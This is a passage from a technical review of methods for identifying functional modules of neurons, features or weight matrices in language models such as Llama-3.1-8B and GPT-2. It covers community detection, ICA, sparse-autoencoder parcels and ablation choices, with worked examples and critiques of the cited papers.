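Shilov and colleagues measure joint use directly. Their procedure for Llama-3.1-8B has four steps:

1. On each of ten million prompts, estimate every neuron's influence on the next token and list the five most influential neurons in each layer. The last two of the 32 layers are left out because influence there seems to be spread over more neurons, so each prompt gives a list of 150.
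2. For every pair of neurons, count the prompts that list both. Join the pair by an edge if they share at least five prompts and the count is at least eight standard deviations higher than their individual frequencies would suggest.
3. Divide the graph into communities with the Leiden algorithm, at six levels of detail.
4. Remove the 17 "always on" neurons, which appear on more than a fifth of the lists, discard communities with more than 128 neurons, and pool the rest.

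The communities are only candidates at this stage, and Shilov and colleagues then test them by ablation on another ten million prompts.

The second step needs a correction for frequency because common neurons will often share a prompt by accident. The paper describes this correction in words but doesn't print the formula. The simplest version assumes that neurons enter the lists independently. If neuron $i$ is on $n_i$ of the $n$ lists and neuron $j$ is on $n_j$, they should then meet $n_i n_j/n$ times. The standard deviation is close to the square root of that number, so a count of $n_{ij}$ meetings gives

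$$z_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij} - n_i n_j/n}{\sqrt{n_i n_j/n}}$$

For ten million prompts, this formula has very different implications for common and rare neurons:

| How often each neuron is listed | Expected meetings | Standard deviation | Meetings needed for $z \ge 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of prompts (100,000) | 1,000 | 31.6 | 1,253 |
| The average for this procedure (about 3,490) | 1.2 | 1.1 | 11 |
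| 100 prompts | 0.001 | 0.03 | 1 |

For the neurons that fire least often, firing together once gives a $z$ of about 32, and firing together five times gives 158. If the model had 10,000 neurons this rare, they would form about 50 million pairs, and around 50,000 of these would fire together once by chance. Practically none would do so five times, so requiring a minimum of five removes these chance edges.

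The formula becomes clearer for two neurons that are equally common. Let $p$ be the share of all prompts that list each of them, and $f$ the share of one neuron's prompts that also list the other. Then

$$z \approx \sqrt{n}\,(f - p)$$

With ten million prompts, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 3,162. The edge weight is therefore the overlap beyond chance, multiplied by a constant that depends only on the number of prompts. If two neurons are each listed on 1% of prompts, their $z$ reaches 8 when 1.25% of the prompts that list one also list the other, instead of the 1% expected by chance. This relationship is weak, but ten million prompts are enough to detect it. Four times as many prompts would double every $z$ for the same model, so the same thresholds would admit weaker relationships.

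A high $z$ also doesn't prove that two neurons work together, because both may simply be listed on prompts about the same subject. A quarter of the main collection came from mathematical web pages. Suppose two neurons are each listed on 4% of those prompts, independently of each other, and on no others. Each is then listed on 1% of all prompts, so the formula gives an expected count of 1,000 prompts that list both. The actual count is 4,000, which gives a $z$ of 95 and an edge that reflects only the shared subject.

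The independence assumption is also slightly wrong for neurons in the same layer, because only five of them can appear on each list. Even if the lists were random, two average neurons from the same layer would appear together about a fifth less often than the formula predicts, so the method is somewhat biased against grouping them.

Finally, the influence scores have no sign. The list can include both neurons that raise the probability of the predicted token and neurons that lower it, and an edge between two neurons with opposite effects looks the same as an edge between two with the same effect. The weight graphs had this limitation too.

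### How dense a community has to be

To turn the graph into groups, Shilov and colleagues use an objective called the constant Potts model, which Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011) proposed in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*. In its simplest form, a higher score is better:

$$H = \sum_c \left[ e_c - \gamma\,\frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{2} \right]$$

Here $e_c$ is the total weight of the edges inside community $c$, $n_c$ is its number of neurons, and $n_c(n_c-1)/2$ is its number of pairs of neurons. Each pair in a community therefore adds its edge weight minus $\gamma$ to the score, so a pair without an edge lowers the score by $\gamma$. Merging two communities raises the score only if the average weight over pairs with one neuron in each community is above $\gamma$.

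Lower values of $\gamma$ produce larger and looser communities. For example, suppose neurons A and B share an edge of weight 300, B and C share another of weight 300, and A and C have no edge. If $\gamma$ is 256, grouping all three scores 600 − 3 × 256 = −168, while grouping only A and B scores 300 − 256 = 44, so C stays out. If $\gamma$ is 128, grouping all three scores 216 and grouping only A and B scores 172, so C joins.

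The independence formula can be used to convert $\gamma$ into an overlap. For equally common neurons, a $\gamma$ of 32 requires the average pair in a community to overlap by about 1 percentage point more than chance. A $\gamma$ of 256 requires about 8 points, and 1,024 requires about 32. The unrelated mathematical neurons, whose $z$ is 95, would be too weakly connected to form a pair at a $\gamma$ of 256, but not at 64 or 32.

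The more common objective is modularity, which the physicist Mark Newman introduced with Michelle Girvan. It compares the links inside each community with the number expected if the links were placed at random:

$$Q = \sum_c \left[ \frac{l_c}{L} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2L}\right)^2 \right]$$

$L$ is the total number of links in the graph, $l_c$ is the number of links inside community $c$, and $d_c$ is the number of link ends at the community's nodes. Because the formula includes $L$, adding nodes to one part of a graph can change the best grouping in another part.

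*Resolution limit in community detection* (Fortunato and Barthélemy, 2007) shows that maximising modularity can miss small communities in a large graph. Its example is a ring of 30 groups, each with five nodes that are all linked to one another, and a single link joins each group to the next. Treating each group as its own community gives a modularity of 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups in pairs gives 0.888, so an algorithm that maximises modularity would not keep the 30 groups separate. If the ring had only 20 of the same groups, keeping them separate would score higher than merging them in pairs. The size of the graph matters because random placement puts fewer links between any two small groups in a larger graph, so even one link between them can exceed the number expected by chance.

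The constant Potts model avoids this dependence on size. Two neighbouring groups in the ring share one of 25 possible links, a density of 0.04. The objective merges them only if $\gamma$ is below 0.04, however long the ring is. This matters for language models, where the method has to detect a community of six neurons in a graph of up to 430,080.

Choosing $\gamma$ is still difficult, though. Suppose one real community is loose, with a weight of 100 between every pair of neurons. Two others are tight, with weights of 400 inside each and 150 between neurons in different ones. Keeping the tight communities separate requires a $\gamma$ above 150, which breaks up the loose one. A $\gamma$ below 100 preserves the loose community but merges the tight ones. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, found a similar problem with versions of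 modularity that have an adjustable resolution. Low settings merge small groups, high settings split large ones, and when group sizes vary widely no setting avoids both errors.

### Searching with the Leiden algorithm

There are again too many groupings to check, so the objective needs a search procedure. The Leiden algorithm, which Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018) introduced in *From Louvain to Leiden*, starts with every node in its own community and repeats three phases:

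1. It visits nodes one at a time and moves each to the community where it raises the objective most, until no single move helps.
2. It refines the result by breaking each community into single nodes and merging them again into well-connected parts. A community may come out whole or in several pieces.
3. It treats each part as a single node and starts again on this smaller graph, with the communities from the first phase as the starting point.

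The older Louvain algorithm lacks the second phase, so it can produce disconnected communities. When a node that holds a community together moves elsewhere, the two parts left behind may have no edge between them, yet moving any single node out would not improve the partition's quality score. Louvain then merges the whole community into one node and can no longer split it. In tests on various networks, up to 16% of Louvain's communities were disconnected in this way.

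Leiden guarantees that every community is connected. Once a full round changes nothing, it also guarantees that moving any single node wouldn't improve the objective, but the grouping may still not be the best possible one. Leiden visits nodes in a random order and makes some merges at random, so two runs on the same graph can produce different communities.

In the next step, Shilov and colleagues remove the "always on" neurons from communities that have already formed, so this guarantee may no longer hold for every community. If one of those neurons was the only connection between two sets of neurons, the two sets would still be listed as one community. There are only 17 such neurons, so this probably affects few communities, but the disconnected ones would be easy to list.

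The Leiden algorithm can also group learned features instead of neurons. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* uses it to find communities in graphs of features that are active together within one layer of Google's Gemma 3.

### Fourteen thresholds

Shilov and colleagues tried 14 values of $\gamma$, starting at 0.25 and doubling each time up to 2,048. They compared them by how many of 8.9 million new prompts the communities explained. A community has to pass the ablation tests for only one layer, so an explanation may cover only a small part of the model's work on a prompt. For each number of values, they found the best combination:

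| Values of $\gamma$ pooled | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| 256 | 5.74% |
| 128, 512 | 8.13% |
| 128, 256, 512 | 9.03% |
| 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 9.66% |
| 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 10.13% |
| 32, 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 10.28% |
| All 14 | 10.37% |

They used the six values in the second-to-last row for the main results. Choosing thresholds on the same prompts used to measure them could exaggerate the result, but they got the same six values when they repeated the choice on the original ten million prompts.

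The other eight values add almost nothing. Very low values probably produce communities that the procedure discards because they are well above the limit of 128 neurons. At a value of 2,048, the independence formula implies that two equally common neurons would have to share about 65% of their prompts to form a community of two, and few pairs are likely to share that many.

Pooling finds communities that any one setting misses. The best pair, 128 and 512, doesn't include 256, the best single value. Neither 128 nor 512 explains more than 5.74% of prompts alone, but together they explain 8.13%, so each must explain at least 2.39% that the other doesn't. This means at least 59% of the prompts that the pair explains are explained at only one of the two settings. Some of those may be near misses, where similar communities fall on either side of a test's threshold. Even so, a researcher who had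 run only one setting would have reported a substantially different set of successes.

Adding communities can never lower the number of explained prompts, so this number can't show that a pool has become too large. Each added community raises the chance that one passes by accident, which is one reason Shilov and colleagues also tested shuffled communities.

The pooled result is no longer a partition. Each run assigns a neuron to at most one community, but the same neuron can be in six different communities across the six runs. This suits neurons with several functions, but it means a neuron may not belong to a single module. Adding up the communities' contributions would also count some neurons more than once. The pool is useful as a catalogue of groups, though it leaves out much of the model.

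### What the communities do

Most of the communities are small. Many have fewer than ten neurons in two or three layers, though some extend across about 15 layers. Reducing the limit from 128 neurons to 16 lowers the share of explained prompts only from 10.3% to about 6.7%.

One community of nine neurons, in nine different layers, helps determine whether the model predicts "is" or "are" after "there". After "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there", the model predicts "are", but with the community removed it predicts "is". Another community of nine neurons detects the plural ending "-s", and removing it makes the model continue as though the preceding word were singular. A community of seven neurons copies names from earlier in the text. Without it, the model predicts a generic word instead of repeating the filename "Delta.exe" from a passage about malware. A community of 42 neurons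 takes part in multiplication, including unit conversions such as kilometres to miles. The simplest example is a community of two neurons in one layer that lower the probability of the word "fraction".

To get an overview, Shilov and colleagues asked the language model gpt-5.6-terra to classify the 5,281 communities found at a $\gamma$ of 256 that explained at least ten new prompts. For each one, it saw up to 100 of the explained prompts, with Llama's predictions before and after the community's removal. It chose from 23 labels, which the researchers had combined into eight classes:

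| Class | Share of explained prompts | Share of communities |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Token suppression | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Sub-word completion | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

Counting communities alone would be misleading. For example, there are only about 150 grammar communities, but the average one explains roughly seven times as many prompts as the average common-phrase community. English has few agreement rules, which apply constantly, but thousands of set phrases that are each rare.

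The classes also differ in depth. Neurons that suppress particular tokens are mostly in the last layers, while those for retrieval and computation are most common around layers 17 to 22. This fits the idea that the model works out an answer in the middle layers and adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens near the end. The labels affect how the communities are grouped into classes, but not which layers their neurons are in.

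These labels have a better basis than the names Yu and colleagues gave their modules, because the language model was given the effects of removing the neurons as well as the texts involved. They still have serious limits. As with Yu and colleagues' modules, the language model was given only positive examples, so it might describe a group as handling a whole grammatical rule when the group handles only a few common cases. Shilov and colleagues warn that labels may be wrong or too broad, and they use the classes only as an illustration.

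The instructions also affect the percentages. The model had to put anything inside program code or markup under a code label before considering grammar, which makes the formatting class larger. The instructions also give expected rates of about 5% and 1.5% for two of the 23 labels, based on a review of 1,378 communities by hand. The model classified one community at a time, so it couldn't check these rates, but seeing them may have made it use those labels less often. "Common phrases" is also broader than its name suggests, since it includes choosing between near-synonyms and choosing "of", "for" or "to" after "demand".

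The shares also don't describe Llama-3.1-8B as a whole. They leave out communities found only at the other five settings, and the roughly 90% of prompts that no community explained. The procedure favors frequent behaviors, because two neurons need at least five shared prompts to get an edge. The share for computation may be small partly because the method scores neurons only at the last token, which misses calculations that begin at earlier positions.

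## Groupings that allow overlap or use other units

Most of the methods described so far assign each neuron to only one module, although Shilov and colleagues' pooled communities can overlap. Other methods allow overlap from the start, or group units other than neurons.

### What a strict partition loses

Take five invented neurons. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 help the model do sums, and neurons 3, 4 and 5 help it work out dates. Each adds 2 to the score of the right answer in the tasks it helps with, and the model answers correctly if the total is at least 5. A partition has to put neuron 3 somewhere. Suppose it produces a sums module {1, 2, 3} and a dates module {4, 5}:

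| Neurons removed | Score on sums | Score on dates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 and 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 6 |

Removing the sums module makes the model fail on dates as well, and the dates module can't produce a correct date without neuron 3. If the modules could overlap, they would be {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}, each containing everything its task needs. Removing either whole module would still break both tasks. But the overlap shows that neuron 3 is shared, so an engineer who wanted to disable only sums would know to remove just neurons 1 and 2.

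Llama-3.1-8B seems to have neurons that affect many tasks. Shilov and colleagues tested six neurons that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". They kept these six and four of the "always on" neurons, and removed all the other neurons in the same six layers. The predictions barely changed, with a median KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) of 0.053, compared with 4.99 when they removed the six vowel neurons. A partition would have to assign each of the four "always on" neurons to a single module, although their influence extends far beyond this task.

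Even overlapping groups of neurons may fail to separate distinct functions. Suppose two neurons have activations $u+v$ and $u-v$, where $u$ matters only for sums and $v$ only for dates. Both neurons belong in both modules, so the grouping doesn't separate sums from dates. But adding the two activations gives $2u$ and subtracting them gives $2v$, so one could remove the information about sums and leave the dates intact. The two functions correspond to directions in activation space rather than to neurons.

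In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for such directions in small recurrent networks trained on 11 simple tasks from cognitive science. They chose two tasks with little in common, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They wanted a double dissociation, in which removing one part of the network harms only the first task and removing another harms only the second. In networks that use tanh, an activation function that levels off at both ends, assigning whole units to the two tasks scored 0.00 on their measure of dissociation. Rotating the space first raised the score to 0.37, and a more flexible linear map raised it to 0.47. In networks that use softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, whole units already scored 0.59.

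This is good evidence that a failed partition doesn't rule out separate functions. The evidence from language models is weaker. The paper's abstract mentions ablation, but its methods section describes a retrieval test for these models. The test checks whether a sentence's nearest neighbours within each set of directions share its grammar or its meaning. This shows that the two kinds of information can be separated, but not that the model uses them separately. The method also needs someone to name two functions in advance, so it can't discover modules by itself.

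### Independent component analysis

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, borrow a method that neuroscientists use on brain scans. A scan records activity at many points in the brain, and the activity at each point may be a mixture of several processes. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover the processes from the mixtures. It assumes that

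$$X = AS$$

where $X$ has a row for each unit and a column for each token, $S$ has a row for each hidden source, and $A$ is the mixing matrix. The entry $A_{ik}$ gives the strength of source $k$ in unit $i$, so column $k$ of $A$ shows which units take part in source $k$. (The paper calls these patterns the rows of $A$, but the equation makes them the columns.) Only $X$ is known, and the algorithm has to estimate both $A$ and $S$.

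The first step is whitening. The algorithm subtracts each unit's mean and then recombines and rescales the signals so that they are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. This doesn't yet recover the sources, because any rotation of whitened data is also white. To choose among the rotations, ICA uses the fact that a mixture of independent signals tends to look more like a normal distribution (a bell curve) than the signals themselves do. It therefore searches for directions in which the data look as little like a normal distribution as possible. The usual way to measure this is

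$$J(w) = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[G(w^\top z)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[G(\nu)\big]\Big)^2, \qquad G(u) = \log\cosh u$$

Here $z$ is the whitened data for one token, $w$ is a direction of length 1, and $\nu$ is a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose two independent sources each equal 1 or −1 with equal probability. The average of $G$ is 0.434 for either source alone, 0.389 for an equal mixture of the two, and 0.375 for the normal variable. The average for either source is further from the normal value than the average for the mixture is, so the search finds the sources.

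Liu and colleagues print a different objective, $\mathbb{E}[G(w^\top z)] - \frac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[(w^\top z)^2]$. After whitening, the second term is always one half, so maximizing this objective would favor directions with a high average of $G$. A source that is 0 on 90% of tokens and about ±3.16 on the rest has an average of only 0.247, so the maximization would miss it. One would expect sparse sources like this in a language model. The paper uses the standard update rule, which finds sources with either high or low averages, so the mistake is probably only in the formula.

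ICA gives every unit a weight in every component, and a cutoff turns each component into a group, which Liu and colleagues call a functional network. Three invented units show how the groups can overlap:

| Unit | Weight in component 1 | Weight in component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

With a cutoff of 1, the networks are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, but raising the cutoff to 1.4 removes the overlap, leaving {1, 2} and {3}. The number of functions a unit seems to have therefore depends partly on the cutoff. Reversing a component's sign in both $A$ and $S$ leaves $X$ unchanged, so the sign is arbitrary and the cutoff should apply to absolute values.

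Liu and colleagues analyse the outputs of the feed-forward layers rather than the hidden neurons discussed so far. GPT-2 has 12 layers with 768 outputs each, which gives 9,216 units, compared with 36,864 hidden neurons. Each output adds up contributions from every hidden neuron in its layer, so masking one output removes a small part of each neuron's effect without removing any neuron completely. Arora and colleagues criticised earlier research on circuits for using these outputs.

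### What masking the networks did

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on eight tasks and then masked (set to zero) all the units in ten functional networks, less than 2% of the total. For comparison, they masked a random 15% of units. They also tried keeping only the units in the networks and masking all other feed-forward outputs, using between 10 and 512 networks. The last column below gives the smallest number of units they could keep and still score within 0.1 points of the unchanged model. The scores are percentages and measure accuracy on every task except SQuAD, which uses F1 (a measure of overlap with the correct answer).

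| Task | Unchanged | Random 15% masked | Ten networks masked | Units kept to match the unchanged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 77.8 | 73.8 | 57.7 | 2,109 (22.9%) |
| MRPC | 79.4 | 79.4 | 73.8 | 759 (8.2%) |
| QQP | 87.6 | 87.2 | 81.0 | 865 (9.4%) |
| SST-2 | 91.6 | 90.8 | 54.4 | 1,357 (14.7%) |
| MNLI | 68.5 | 68.8 | 60.0 | 1,242 (13.5%) |
| QNLI | 87.5 | 85.7 | 68.1 | 3,168 (34.4%) |
| AG News | 86.1 | 84.9 | 55.6 | 1,606 (17.4%) |
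| SQuAD | 34.0 | 31.5 | 13.4 | 1,262 (13.7%) |

Masking the networks does far more damage than masking a much larger number of randomly chosen units. The claim that less than a tenth of the units can match the original performance holds for only two of the eight tasks, though a somewhat larger share is enough for most of the others.

It is less clear that the networks are the reason. On AG News, a test of sorting news stories by topic, masking one network of 36 units lowered accuracy to 57.5%, almost as far as masking all ten. Masking any one of six other networks had little effect, leaving accuracy at 83.9% or higher. The ten networks have 366 members but contain fewer than 184 different units, so each unit belongs to at least two networks on average. A few influential units shared by several networks could cause most of the accuracy loss when any of those networks is masked.

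The method makes this fairly likely because the mixing matrix keeps the original scale of the data, so an output with very high variance gets large weights and easily passes the cutoff. Removing such outputs might break the model regardless of how they were grouped. An equal number of the highest-variance outputs would be a better baseline than random units.

The two larger models, which answered from prompts without further training, failed almost completely with ten networks masked:

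| Task | Qwen2.5-3B, unchanged | Qwen2.5-3B, masked | ChatGLM3-6B, unchanged | ChatGLM3-6B, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 69.1 | 0.0 | 68.9 | 0.0 |
| MRPC | 62.8 | 1.7 | 81.6 | 4.4 |
| SST-2 | 84.4 | 0.0 | 93.9 | 14.2 |
| MNLI | 27.3 | 0.0 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| QNLI | 39.5 | 0.0 | 10.7 | 0.5 |
| AG News | 71.9 | 0.0 | 91.3 | 0.3 |
| SQuAD | 21.0 | 0.6 | 90.2 | 3.6 |

An accuracy of zero on a question with two possible answers is much worse than guessing. The masked models had evidently stopped producing usable answers, and so had lost a more general ability than judging grammar or sentiment. Liu and colleagues report no random baseline for these two models.

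Keeping only the networks gave uneven results in the larger models. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.6% on AG News with 7,423 of its 73,728 outputs (about a tenth) and 72.8% with 10,274, slightly above the unchanged model. Its CoLA results look better than they are, because it scored exactly 69.13% both unchanged and with four different numbers of networks, and calling every sentence grammatical gives the same score.

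### Pruning with functional networks

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks*, fix two of these problems. They record the two factors that make up each gated neuron's activation, so they are working with real neurons, and they standardise each signal so that scale matters less. Because ICA is slow on so many units, they run it on each layer separately. They use a version of ICA that looks for components whose patterns across neurons, rather than across tokens, are independent.

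They ran the analysis on 40 texts at a time, extracted 128 networks from each run, and kept every neuron that passed the cutoff in any network. With 3,200 texts, that made 80 runs and 10,240 networks per layer. Merging the networks leaves only a list of neurons to keep, with no record of which neurons belong together.

The most informative comparison is with FLAP, which scores neurons individually by how much their activity fluctuates. With 20% of Vicuna-7B removed, average accuracy over six tasks was 54.2% for the ICA method and 52.8% for FLAP without its correction term. For Llama-2-7B-chat, the two were tied at 52.9%. With 30% removed, they were nearly level on Vicuna (50.0% and 49.9%), and FLAP was ahead on Llama (50.0% to 48.8%). The ICA method works about as well as good alternatives, but these results don't show that preserving whole networks helps, because one would then expect a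 clearer advantage over a method that ignores groups.

The number of components also matters. In a smaller test on Vicuna, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) fell from 22.3 with 10 components to 18.5 with 256, then rose to 20.2 with 512. Liu and colleagues suspect that the algorithm hadn't converged at 512. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses a related analysis to detect whether one model derives from another.

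### Parcels of learned features

If neurons mix unrelated functions, one can instead group the features that a sparse autoencoder learns. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) do this for three models, mainly Google's Gemma2-2B, in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*. They call the groups parcels, after the areas into which neuroscientists divide the cortex. Gemma2-2B has 16,384 of these features in each of its 26 layers, or about 426,000 in total.

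The researchers collected datasets for 45 capabilities, such as language understanding, and recorded each feature's average activation on every sentence of the answers. They discarded features that were almost always inactive, and then those that responded too broadly, which they measured by

$$G(x) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{mean}(|x|)^2}{\mathrm{mean}(x^2)}$$

where $x$ is the feature's list of activations. A feature with the same activation on every sentence scores 0, and one with the same activation on a tenth of the sentences and zero elsewhere scores 0.9. In Gemma2-2B, they set the cutoff at the median score.

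They then compressed the remaining lists, keeping at least 80% of the variance, and ran a variant of k-means. It assigns feature $j$, in layer $\ell_j$, to the parcel $p$ with the lowest cost:

$$J(j,p) = 1 - \cos(z_j, \mu_p) + 0.01 \sum_{\ell} r_{p,\ell}\,|\ell - \ell_j|$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature's compressed list, $\mu_p$ is the normalised average for the parcel, and $r_{p,\ell}$ is the share of the parcel's features in layer $\ell$. The last term discourages parcels from spreading over distant layers. For a feature in layer 20, the penalty is 0.1 higher for a parcel entirely in layer 10 than for one entirely in layer 20, so the feature joins the layer 10 parcel only if its cosine similarity to that parcel is at least 0.1 higher.

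Each selected feature belongs to exactly one parcel, but a neuron can contribute to features in many parcels, so this grouping still allows for neurons with several functions.

To choose the number of parcels, Sun and colleagues tried every multiple of 10 up to 300 and combined three measures into a score. The gap statistic, which compares how tight the clusters are with what is expected in data without clusters, had a weight of 0.4. The quality of the parcels' written descriptions and the lack of repetition among them each had a weight of 0.3, and both relied on a language model's judgement. The score was highest, at 0.771, for 270 parcels. The score is meaningful only within this comparison, because the researchers rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 over the numbers they tried. The chosen number is also close to the upper limit of 300, so a search up to 600 might have chosen a different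 one.

### Whether the parcels are coherent and stable

For each parcel, the researchers took the ten texts that activated it most and measured their similarity with a separate embedding model, which turns texts into vectors. The average similarity was 0.638 within parcels and 0.433 between them. The test statistic has the highest value possible for 270 parcels, which means that every parcel's texts were more similar to each other than to those of other parcels, on average.

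This shows that parcels respond to recognisable kinds of text, but the test is easy because the clustering groups features that respond to the same sentences, and a parcel's top texts may often come from the same dataset. A comparison with random groups of features would show how much of the difference the parcels explain. Another test did include random clusters, and used the written descriptions to predict how active each parcel would be on new data. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B, against 0.17 for the best alternative, and 0.21 against 0.15 in Gemma2-9B-IT. The descriptions help predict activity, but they leave most of the variation unexplained.

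Sun and colleagues also call the parcels stable. They repeated the clustering with four levels of compression and four numbers of iterations, which gave 16 partitions. They compared these with the Jaccard score, the number of features two parcels share divided by the number in either, after matching each parcel to its closest counterpart. The average was 0.786:

| Settings compared | Average similarity |
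|---|---|
| Same compression, different number of iterations | 0.999 |
| 75% of variance kept against 80%, 85% or 90% | 0.649 |
| 80% against 85% or 90% | 0.725 |
| 85% against 90% | 1.000 |

The first row shows only that the clusters had stopped changing by 30 iterations. The published parcels use the 80% setting, so the most relevant figure is 0.725, which means a noticeable share of features changes parcel when the compression changes slightly. The perfect agreement between 85% and 90% is surprising, since k-means would normally produce at least slightly different clusters from different data. The researchers report no test of whether the parcels stay the same across different random starts, which is what k-means users would usually take "stable" to mean.

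### Changing a parcel's activity

Sun and colleagues intervene on a parcel by adding or subtracting the directions of all its features in the model's internal representation. To suppress a parcel, they subtract each feature at its highest recorded activation from every token, even where the feature is inactive. This changes the representation much more than switching the parcel off would, so it can't show that the model needed the parcel.

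They tested whether suppressing the parcel most strongly linked to a capability did more harm than suppressing an unrelated one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average log probability of the correct answer's tokens fell by 1.08 for the linked parcel and 0.17 for the unrelated one, which left a typical token with about 34% and 84% of its original probability, respectively. In Gemma2-9B-IT, the drops were 0.11 and 0.03. In the reverse test, which compared linked with unrelated capabilities, three of six comparisons in these two models were not statistically significant.

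The difference in Llama is large, but the test is partly circular. The researchers linked parcels to a capability based partly on how much steering each parcel changed the model's answers on that capability's datasets.

Another test checked whether amplifying a parcel moved the model's answers towards the parcel's description. It used the best result over several strengths and left out examples in which the answer didn't change, which both make success more likely. The practical results are more convincing. Steering selected parcels in Llama-3.1-8B raised the share of harmful requests it refused from 23.2% to 30.2% on one benchmark and from 72.4% to 79.8% on another. Steering barely changed how often the model gave in to a user's opinion on factual questions (26.4% to 25.3%).

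### Communities of weight matrices

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, use "module" to mean a whole weight matrix. Each layer has four of these in its attention part and three in its feed-forward part, so Llama-2-7B, with 32 layers, has 224. Each feed-forward matrix contains weights from every neuron in its layer.

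They linked the matrices to skills in three steps:

1. They gave GPT-3.5 a list of 53 cognitive skills and up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets, and had it choose the skills that each question needs.
2. For each dataset, they pruned the weights that mattered least. The link between a dataset and a matrix is the share of the matrix's weights that survived, multiplied by 1 minus the change in accuracy. If 80% of the weights survive and accuracy falls by 10 points, the link is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.
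3. They combined the two sets of links to give each matrix a profile of skills, joined matrices with similar profiles, and looked for communities with the Louvain algorithm.

The skill labels are a weak point. They include echoic memory (brief memory for sounds), and it is hard to see how a written question could need it. The researchers also grouped the skills into communities and compared these with standard categories such as memory and language. Agreement was close to chance, with an adjusted Rand index between −0.05 and 0.08, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means chance agreement.

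Bhandari and colleagues tested whether the communities of matrices matter by training Llama-2, its chat version and Vicuna further on datasets that matched a community's skills. They trained only the matrices in that community, an equal number of randomly chosen matrices, or all the matrices. Training all the matrices gave the highest accuracy. Training only the community changed the weights most but gave no higher accuracy than training the random set. They conclude that skills in language models are distributed, and that training should draw on the whole network instead of targeting particular modules.

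That advice is reasonable for choosing which matrices to train, but the experiment is weak evidence about whether the original model has modules. Training everything gives the model more weights to adjust, which would often help even if its skills were well separated. The random sets were also close substitutes, since each replacement was the same kind of matrix from one or two layers away. Above all, whole matrices are too coarse a unit, because no grouping of them could separate the nine neurons that help Llama-3.1-8B choose between "is" and "are" from the thousands of others in their layers.

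### What each option gives up

| Option | What it groups | Can a neuron serve several groups? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict partition | Neurons | No | Any record of shared neurons |
| Functional networks (Liu and colleagues) | Layer outputs, or neurons within one layer | Yes | Fixed boundaries, which now depend on a cutoff, and contributions that add up without double counting |
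| Parcels (Sun and colleagues) | Learned features | Yes, through different features | Much of the model's activity, and a direct list of neurons to edit or remove |
| Communities of weight matrices (Bhandari and colleagues) | Whole matrices | Only through its different weights | All differences between neurons in a layer |
| Separate directions (Saha and colleagues) | Combinations of units | Yes | The ability to find functions that nobody has named |

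ICA is the most direct of these options for finding overlapping groups of actual neurons across a whole model. Liu and colleagues applied it to layer outputs across a whole model and to neurons one layer at a time, and they propose analysing all layers together in future work. The main obstacle is the number of neurons. They note that brain researchers typically use ICA on no more than 100,000 points, while Llama-2-7B has about 350,000 neurons.

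## Testing modules by removing or keeping their neurons

Every grouping described so far, strict or overlapping, is a guess about which neurons work together. Researchers can test the guess by replacing the activations of a module's neurons while the model runs and measuring what the model can no longer do. They can also keep the module's activations and replace those of the other neurons.

### What to put in place of an activation

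Removing a neuron means replacing its activation with another number. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares the common choices. Zero ablation uses 0. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average over many texts (20,000 samples in that study, with a separate average for each position in the text). Resample ablation uses the activation from another randomly chosen text. Counterfactual ablation uses the activation from a paired text with a different correct answer.

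Take an invented neuron whose activation $h$ is 6 after a plural subject and 4 after a singular one. The model's preference for "are" over "is" equals $2(h-5)$, and half of the test sentences have plural subjects:

| Source of the replacement | Value of $h$ | Preference after a plural | Preference after a singular | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 6 or 4 | 2 | −2 | 100% |
| Zero | 0 | −10 | −10 | 50% |
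| Mean | 5 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Random other sentence | 6 or 4 | 2 or −2 | 2 or −2 | 50% on average |
| Same sentence with the other kind of subject | 4 or 6 | −2 | 2 | 0% |

Mean ablation reduces the model to chance accuracy, as expected when it loses the information about whether the subject is singular or plural. Zero ablation gives the same accuracy, but the model assigns "is" a very high probability after every subject, because 0 is far outside the neuron's usual range. Counterfactual ablation makes every answer wrong. A neuron with the same role can therefore produce a 50-point drop in accuracy with one method and a 100-point drop with another.

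Zero ablation is most misleading for neurons that are always active. If this neuron's activation were 5 after every subject, it would carry no information about number, but setting it to zero would still push the preference to −10. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that a drop after zero ablation may occur because zero is an unusual value for the neuron rather than because the neuron is important.

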